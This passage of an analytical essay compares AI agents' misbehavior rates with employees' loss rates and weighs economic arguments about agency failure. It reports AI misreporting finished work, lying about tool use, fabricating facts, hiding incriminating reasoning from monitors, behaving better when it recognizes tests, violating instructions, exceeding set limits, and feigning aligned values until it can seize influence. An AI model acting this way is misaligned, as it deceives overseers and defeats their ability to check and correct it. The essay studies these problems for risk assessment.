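But a list of incidents can't give a rate, because it doesn't show how many times agents were run. Three breached organizations could be the result of a hundred test runs or a million, and they could count as three incidents or one, since they followed from the same misconfiguration. The list will grow as companies use more agents, even if each agent behaves better than before. Like records of employee fraud, it includes only what people notice, and agents that falsify their records are harder to catch.

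Larger catalogs don't show how often agents misbehave either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, of which 158 involved confirmed harm. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, appeared in 97 reports and its competitor Cursor in 37, but if Claude Code did three times as much work, it would have the lower rate of reported misuse. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which includes research demonstrations as well as real harm, also presents its counts as descriptions of its own catalog rather than estimates of how common each problem is.

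Catalogs are more useful for finding causes. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) examined 72 incidents that caused harm outside the laboratory. The main cause was the agent acting on the wrong target in 23 of them, and authority that nobody had checked in 21. Acting on the wrong target can be an honest mistake, but many reports leave out the conversation before the harmful step, which makes it hard to tell a mistake from a deliberate breach.

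### Rates from ordinary use

Measuring ordinary use also avoids the problem that models can recognize tests. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the test will understate how often it misbehaves. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its work came from tests or real users. It classified 99% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of those from real use.

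The same study, by researchers at OpenAI, estimated how often its models misbehave in real ChatGPT conversations. Another model read a large sample of replies and labeled 20 kinds of undesired behavior, including these:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 322 |
| Misrepresenting finished work | 256 | 259 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 247 |
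| Lying about its use of tools | 65 | 207 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16 | 8 |

GPT-5.4 misrepresented its work in about one of every 386 replies. It lied about tools more than three times as often as GPT-5.2, while its rates of other misbehavior fell or barely changed, so different kinds of misbehavior don't all rise or fall together from one model to the next.

These are probably the best published rates for everyday use, but they are a poor guide to agents at work. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent and every conversation with an attached file. The method also can't measure behavior that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). An agent that did something disastrous once in ten million replies would probably look harmless.

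In an OpenAI simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. This ratio doesn't show how often either model misbehaved. Some of the difference could also reflect weaker detection, because OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there.

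The best evidence from outside the AI companies comes from logs that software developers made public. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 sessions with coding agents and counts 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done, or nearly 0.8 per session. In 38% of the episodes the agent had violated an explicit instruction, and in 23% it had misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early. An episode could count toward both percentages.

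About 90% of the episodes led only to wasted effort or lost trust, and another 8% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven, or about one per 1,900 sessions, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent finalized a software release without confirmation, and in another, an agent deleted unsaved work.

The count of 11 is uncertain because a language model judged how serious each episode was, and it matched the experts' judgment in only 64% of a sample. If the model missed serious damage in 1% of the other episodes, the true number would be about 170. The logs also leave out both problems that developers fixed without comment and the private projects where most companies do their work.

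The mild outcomes depended on people watching. The log showed how the problem was resolved in 9% of episodes, and the agent corrected itself without prompting in only 3% of those. An agent working overnight with no one to object might do more damage even if it made errors at the same rate. Tang and colleagues found that episodes per message fell over time, but the shares of episodes involving violated instructions and inaccurate reports grew.

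### Why no human figure matches

No published study appears to have put employees through the scenarios that researchers use to test agents. The existing figures for people can't fill the gap, because they come from ordinary workplaces while the most alarming figures for agents come from tests designed to expose problems. To convert a test result into a rate at work, a researcher would also need to know how often the same situation arises there:

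rate at work = share of tasks with that situation × rate in the test.

An agent that misbehaves in 29.2% of such situations would misbehave in 292 of every 100,000 tasks if the situations arose in one task out of 100, but in about three if they arose in one out of 10,000. Nobody has measured how often they arise. Even with that figure, the resulting rate would apply only to agents without their usual filters, whereas human loss rates come from workplaces with their usual controls.

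The units don't match either. Surveys count employees who misbehaved in a year, and Ponemon counts insider incidents per organization per year, but developers count replies or runs. An assistant that sent 20 replies each working day would send about 5,000 in a year. At GPT-5.4's rate, about 13 of them would misrepresent finished work. At least one misrepresentation would be almost certain, so a survey that counted the assistant as an employee would record it as a rule-breaker. If it sent all 5,000 replies in one afternoon, all 13 or so misrepresentations would occur that afternoon.

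Converting the figures to dollars would solve this, but few of them include a cost. If each episode in Tang and colleagues' logs took a developer five minutes to deal with, developers would lose an average of about four minutes per session. Much of that loss would come from misunderstandings and faulty code, which the estimates for human employees try to exclude.

A fair comparison would give people and AI agents the same work under the same checks. The call-center experiment by Nagin and colleagues offers a model, because the company could identify false pledges whether or not the callers expected to be caught. A charity could give human callers and AI agents similar donor lists, the same targets and the same risk of a callback, then measure the number of false pledges per 1,000 calls and the cost of each.

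## Is the human loss rate a fair benchmark for AI?

If the charity ran that experiment and found that its AI agents invented as many pledges as its human callers, it would still have to decide whether that rate is acceptable. One reason to think it is acceptable is that organizations already get by with imperfect staff. The plumbing supplies distributor probably loses 1% to 4% of its revenue to employees' self-interest in an ordinary year and can still make a profit, so it could presumably afford to lose that much to AI agents.

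The economist Robin Hanson and the AI Impacts researcher Katja Grace have made arguments that support this view. Both argued that advanced AI wouldn't necessarily cause a catastrophe if its alignment were imperfect, but neither proposes the employee loss rate as a standard.

### Why agency losses might stay modest

Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) treats the risk from AI as a conflict between principals and agents. An agent can earn more than the principal would otherwise have to pay, because the principal and rival agents can't see everything the agent knows and does. Economists call the extra pay an agency rent. The principal may also get less of what it wanted, which Hanson calls agency failure.

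He finds it plausible that both grow roughly in line with the activity. Suppose AI doubles the distributor's value added from $30 million to $60 million, and its agency losses also double, from $2 million to $4 million. The company then has $56 million left instead of $28 million. It would be worse off than before only if its losses rose above $32 million, 16 times their original level.

Hanson knows of nothing in the economic literature that suggests losses grow this way as agents get smarter. Economists' models typically assume perfectly rational agents, who are in a sense infinitely smart, yet the rents those agents earn are "limited and modest." He gives the example of a twelve-year-old who inherits a fortune or a kingdom and needs people to manage it, and says it isn't obvious that smarter managers would leave the child worse off. He argues that anyone who thinks AI is radically different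 should have to explain why.

Hanson's framework doesn't imply that AI agents and employees will have the same loss rate. He lists several things that make agency problems worse: agents can hide more, results are harder to measure, agents are more unusual, or agents can coordinate more easily. AI could make unusual agents less of a problem, because a company that can choose among several similar systems doesn't depend on any one of them. But AI agents may coordinate more easily than employees. In the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, one agent left instructions that later agents found and used.

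Hanson also thought it was too early to put much effort into the problem, and he expected to see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late (*Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, 2019). AI agents have since broken into real organizations' computers. This fits his prediction but weakens his case for waiting, since people now have failures to study.

### How close is close enough?

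In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) points out that people would probably disagree about values even after a lot of reflection, so human values cover a range. She argues that if an AI system's values fell within that range, we should expect a future shaped by that system to be no worse than one shaped by other people.

Incentives make a wider range of values tolerable. Grace notes that particularly evil people usually do nothing too objectionable, because it isn't in their interests. The wholesaler of bathroom fittings relies on this. She doesn't know what her storemen would do with unlimited power, and she doesn't need to as long as they expect to lose their jobs for stealing.

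So even if nobody can align AI perfectly, disaster may not follow. That depends on how large a gap between AI and human values would be safe, which Grace says is unknown, and on how large the actual gap is, which she thinks could be small. A child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but image generators that learned from many examples almost never do. AI that learns values from many examples might likewise avoid leaving out anything essential.

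She concedes that a system that understands it is in training might pretend to have the intended values, in which case its real values could be almost anything. She also concedes that incentives can probably keep a smaller range of values in check as AI becomes more capable. A good audit that would keep a dishonest bookkeeper from stealing may not stop a system that can outwit the auditor.

Grace also compares AI with corporations, which pursue profit and can do things no individual can. Nobody knows how to give corporations exactly the right goals, yet people don't generally expect them to end humanity. So an argument that AI will do so must rest on some difference between the two. Grace considers the possibility that the difference is people, who make up corporations and can partly restrain them. A manager who wants to dump toxic waste in a river needs a driver, and the driver may refuse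 or call the police. If AI agents do both jobs, the company might lose that check.

### Ordinary losses before a disaster

Hanson was replying to Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which describes two ways people could lose control of AI. In the first, AI makes it much easier to pursue goals that are easy to measure. A police force that uses AI to reduce reported crime might discourage complaints rather than prevent crime. Christiano expects that for a while the results would look much like corporate lobbying or the agency problems that human institutions already have.

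In the second, training produces some systems that seek influence. Being useful is a good way to gain influence, so these systems would behave well until they could keep their power without people's cooperation. Christiano considers it very plausible that training would produce such systems, but he doesn't know how often.

If he is right, a loss rate measured during the period of good behavior could be badly misleading. An AI system could pay the distributor's suppliers for three years without losing a cent, then empty the account in the fourth. Until then, it would appear to perform at least as well as any human bookkeeper. Some embezzlers do the same on a smaller scale, which is partly why most of the perpetrators in ACFE's files had no known history of discipline for fraud.

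A harmless AI system and one plotting to steal could both have a clean record, so the record isn't evidence of a plot. To tell them apart, an employer needs other evidence, such as tests of what the system does when it has a real chance to take the money. Waiting for a warning may not work either. Christiano thinks that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may see no medium-sized ones before a very large one.

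### What the economic models leave out

Hanson took Christiano to be predicting enormous agency rents. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether he was, and he said no. He expects AI systems to earn rents that make them collectively richer and more influential, but he expects the greatest danger to come later, if they end up in conflict with people.

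Carlier and Davidson give the analogy of an agent who uses her earnings to buy a gun and later shoots the principal. The agency rent includes her earnings but not the shooting. Agency rents can therefore be small even when the agent causes a disaster, and a firm's loss rate has the same limitation.

They also consider a scenario in which one system suddenly becomes far more capable than any other and does something its designers never thought of. Most economic models rule this out by assuming that the principal knows every action the agent could take. The economist Daniel Garrett told them it would be easy to write a model without that assumption. For example, a principal might reward an agent for lowering carbon dioxide without realizing that one way to do it would kill everyone. Catastrophe follows so directly from such a model that economists may see little reason to publish it. Existing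 models therefore lack catastrophes mostly because of what they assume.

Carlier and Davidson give several other reasons why the literature settles little:

- After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent.
- Results depend heavily on the details of each model, so a finding about one kind of job may not hold for another.
- Most models assume that courts enforce contracts, which they might not be able to do against very powerful AI.
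- Most models assume that agents work for pay. This may matter less, because a model could replace wages with something else an AI system needs, such as computing power.

These gaps don't show that AI agents would extract large rents, either. Rents tend to be higher when tasks are complex and hard to monitor. But a company can copy AI systems much more easily than it can train new employees, and competition among the systems could push rents down.

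In the comments, Hanson objected that the same complaint applies to any economic theory, since every theory rests on simplified assumptions. He also noted that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do. Both points are fair, but they don't fill the gap that Carlier and Davidson found. If almost no models include an agent who is smarter than the principal, the literature can't show that such an agent is safe. Hanson's twelve-year-old is an example of that situation, but he offers it as an intuition rather than a result.

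Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, argues that agency losses look modest in economics because economists study places where institutions punish the worst abuses. For worse losses, he points to child rulers whose agents turned on them. Richard III, the official protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, reigned for 36 days before his main administrator deposed him.

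One commenter replied that a list of deposed children is a biased sample. A better test would be whether advisers deposed child rulers more often than adult ones. If they deposed both equally often, a wide gap in ability between ruler and adviser might not matter much. Nobody in the discussion had the data to check this. Another commenter suggested that more capable agents might produce both bigger successes and more damaging failures, so the average result could improve while the worst results got worse.

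### What the human rate measures

Even if AI never caused a catastrophe, the human loss rate would be hard to use as a standard for everyday work. The rate reflects how people behave when they could lose their wages, jobs or freedom, and it changes when those penalties change, as it did with the nurses in Udaipur.

Many of those controls don't transfer to AI. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that performance pay relies on self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack, and that giving them self-interest might make misalignment worse.

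Companies can control AI agents in different ways from employees. They can record every step an agent takes, test it in thousands of staged situations and cut off its access within seconds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes controls that apply as an agent acts and limit which tools it may use and how. The fairest comparison is therefore between people and AI agents that each work under suitable controls, with the cost of those controls included. If AI agents cause $1 million in losses a year and checking them costs $2 million, the total is $3 million. Staff who cause $2 million in losses and cost $500,000 to check are cheaper, at $2.5 million.

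The usual human figures also describe a typical year and leave out most disasters. The worst cases may differ for AI, because copies of one model could fail together, agents can do damage before anyone notices, some may pursue goals with no natural stopping point, and an AI system may have no stake in human survival.

Badly chosen goals may do less harm when employees put only limited effort into meeting them. *How business solved the human alignment problem* notes that people don't always work to the best of their abilities. If the distributor pays a bonus for each customer visit, a sales representative might add a few pointless visits and then stop. An AI agent built to maximize visits could book thousands overnight.

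The benchmark also mostly misses harm to others, because employers mainly count their own losses. Grace's *Misalignment and misuse* (2020) describes a likely path to bad outcomes in which AI gives its users what they want at the expense of resources they don't own or care about. If a distributor's AI sales agent talks plumbers into buying fittings they don't need, the distributor's revenue rises and its measured loss rate falls. Human sales staff do this too, but an AI system could cause the employer the same losses as they do while harming customers much more.

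The human loss rate partly reflects how much it costs to catch people. That cost doesn't justify tolerating the same losses from an AI agent if the company can check the agent's records for a few cents. But where AI is harder to check than people, reaching the human rate could be very expensive.

Checking an AI's work can be difficult. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is based mainly on one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with newer models. The models often exaggerated what they had done and played down problems, mostly on large tasks or ones that were hard to check. When the researcher asked another copy to review the work, it sometimes believed a misleading write-up and concluded that the task was finished.

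The researcher would consider a human colleague who behaved this way "pathologically dishonest". An employer might also worry about theft, since people who admit to one kind of misconduct in surveys tend to admit to others. But Redwood Research cautions that traits that go together in people don't necessarily go together in AI. An AI that exaggerates its progress may be no more likely than others to steal, and honest progress reports don't rule out other dangers. The researcher also used the AI on unusually difficult tasks, and gave a roughly 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year.

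### A thousand harmful acts a month

The amount of work that AI does can make the same rate look either reassuring or alarming. One harmful act in every 10,000 tasks sounds rare. But if a company's AI agents complete 10 million tasks a month, the total is

10,000,000 / 10,000 = 1,000 harmful acts a month.

People might do just as much harm. If an employee completes 50 tasks a day and works 20 days a month, the company would need 10,000 employees to do the same work. At the same rate of harm, each employee would commit one harmful act every ten months, and together they would commit 1,000 a month. If long breaks counted as harmful, that rate would be unusually low for a workforce. On the rough assumptions used earlier, the average retail employee in Clark and Hollinger's survey took about 22 long breaks a year.

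To find out whether the AI agents are really as safe as the employees, the company would have to hold several things equal.

| What to hold equal | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Tasks and opportunities | An AI agent that only drafts letters looks more honest than a bookkeeper who can make payments |
| Definition of a harmful act | The company counts an agent's mistakes but only an employee's deliberate misconduct |
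| Chance of detection | The company finds an agent's minor offenses in its records but never hears about an employee's |
| Strength of controls | An agent without its usual filters competes with closely supervised staff |
| Amount of work | The company compares a year of one employee's work with a year of work by thousands of agents |
| Measure of harm | A late reply counts the same as a forged payment, or harm to customers doesn't count |

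Separating mistakes from misconduct is especially hard with AI. Kolt argues that AI agents often lack competence rather than motivation, and the Redwood researcher often couldn't tell which was the cause. The simplest solution is to count all harmful acts by employees and AI, whatever the reason. But the estimates of losses from employees' self-interest try to exclude honest mistakes, so the company would need new data on its staff.

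AI may also change which tasks are worth doing. At $25 an hour, an employee who completes 50 tasks in an eight-hour day costs $4 per task, so the company gives her only tasks worth more than $4. If an AI agent costs 10 cents per task, the company can also profit from tasks worth 20 cents. Suppose the agent matches the human rate of one harmful act per 10,000 tasks, and each act costs customers $5,000 on average. The expected harm is then 50 cents per task, so each 20-cent task earns the company 10 cents but does more harm than good overall. Hanson's assumption that benefits and losses grow together would fail here, because the additional tasks are worth less than the original ones.

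A proper comparison also takes a lot of data. A researcher would need about 235,000 tasks from each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of one harmful act per 10,000 tasks from a rate of two, at the usual 5% significance level. One employee would take about 20 years to do that many tasks, so the comparison is feasible for a company with hundreds of employees.

Rates of rare disasters are much harder to compare. Even 30 million tasks without a disaster would show only that the rate is no higher than about one in 10 million, with 95% confidence. The distributor's 400 employees would need more than six years to complete that many tasks. The AI agents would need three months, but the result would hold only if the risk on each task were independent of the risk on the others.

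### Three possible rules

A company could require AI to match the human average, require it to match the human record on very large losses, or keep reducing misbehavior until further prevention would cost more than all the harm it averts. These rules can lead to different decisions. Suppose the distributor is choosing between its current staff and two AI systems to pay its suppliers. It loses some money to small thefts by the staff, and there is a small chance that one of them will steal $1 million. One AI system makes many small unauthorized payments. The other almost never misbehaves but could conceivably cause a huge loss.

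| Who makes the payments | Small losses per year | Yearly chance of a large loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current staff | $20,000 | 3% chance of $1 million | $50,000 |
| Sloppy AI system | $80,000 | 1% chance of $1 million | $90,000 |
| Risky AI system | $0 | 0.1% chance of $40 million | $40,000 |

If AI only has to match the human average, the distributor can use the risky system but not the sloppy one. To apply this standard, the distributor needs to know the average loss from people and from AI on the same work, and its own records would be a poor guide. The risky system has a 99% chance of going ten years without a large loss, and it would look perfect the whole time. By this standard, a $40 million loss is also only 40 times as bad as a $1 million loss, although it would probably bankrupt the company.

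Matching the human tail means that AI must be no more likely than people to cause very large losses. The distributor could then use the sloppy system but not the risky one, provided it compared the chance of a loss at every large size. If it compared only the chance of losing at least $1 million, the risky system would pass, because its chance is 0.1% and the staff's is 3%. This rule requires data on rare losses from many companies, including those that went bankrupt. It could also permit a lot of harm, because human traders have cost banks billions through fraud, and an AI trader that occasionally did the same could still pass.

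The third rule doesn't use the human rate as a target. Suppose a second check on unusual payments would cost the distributor $15,000 a year and halve the risky system's chance of causing a large loss. The check would avert an expected $20,000 in losses, so the distributor should buy it even though the system already loses less than the staff on average. If a large loss would also cost suppliers $20 million, the check would avert an expected $30,000 in total harm, which would strengthen the case for buying it.

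This rule can also be more lenient than matching the human average. Using staff instead of the sloppy system would reduce expected losses by $40,000 a year. If the staff cost $60,000 more than the system, the distributor should keep the system, unless there is a cheaper way to prevent the system's small losses.

The third rule is the best in principle, because it counts harm to outsiders and requires more prevention when prevention is cheap. But it needs the most data: the cost of each safeguard, how much harm it prevents, who bears that harm and how likely the worst outcomes are. If the chance of the $40 million loss could be anywhere from 0.001% to 0.1%, halving it is worth somewhere between $200 and $20,000 a year, so the distributor can't tell whether a check that costs $15,000 is worth buying. The rule also requires putting a price on deaths and other harm that money can't undo, and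 it could allow a company to profit at strangers' expense without compensating them.

The human average is a more reasonable standard for work where no single mistake can do much damage, such as sorting customer inquiries. Requiring perfection there would make little sense if the alternative is an employee who also makes mistakes. Even so, Grace argues that employers have a reason to prefer people when they can't verify how an AI system will behave, because a safe system still looks risky to them.

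Companies can make more work fit that description by limiting what an AI system can do. The distributor could keep only $200,000 in the risky system's account and have a person approve every transfer into it. The system could then lose at most $200,000 before someone had to approve more money, and the company wouldn't need to know the exact odds of a $40 million loss. The wholesaler does something similar when she requires her signature on large discounts. The limit helps only if the system can't get around it, and some AI agents have already exceeded limits people set for them.
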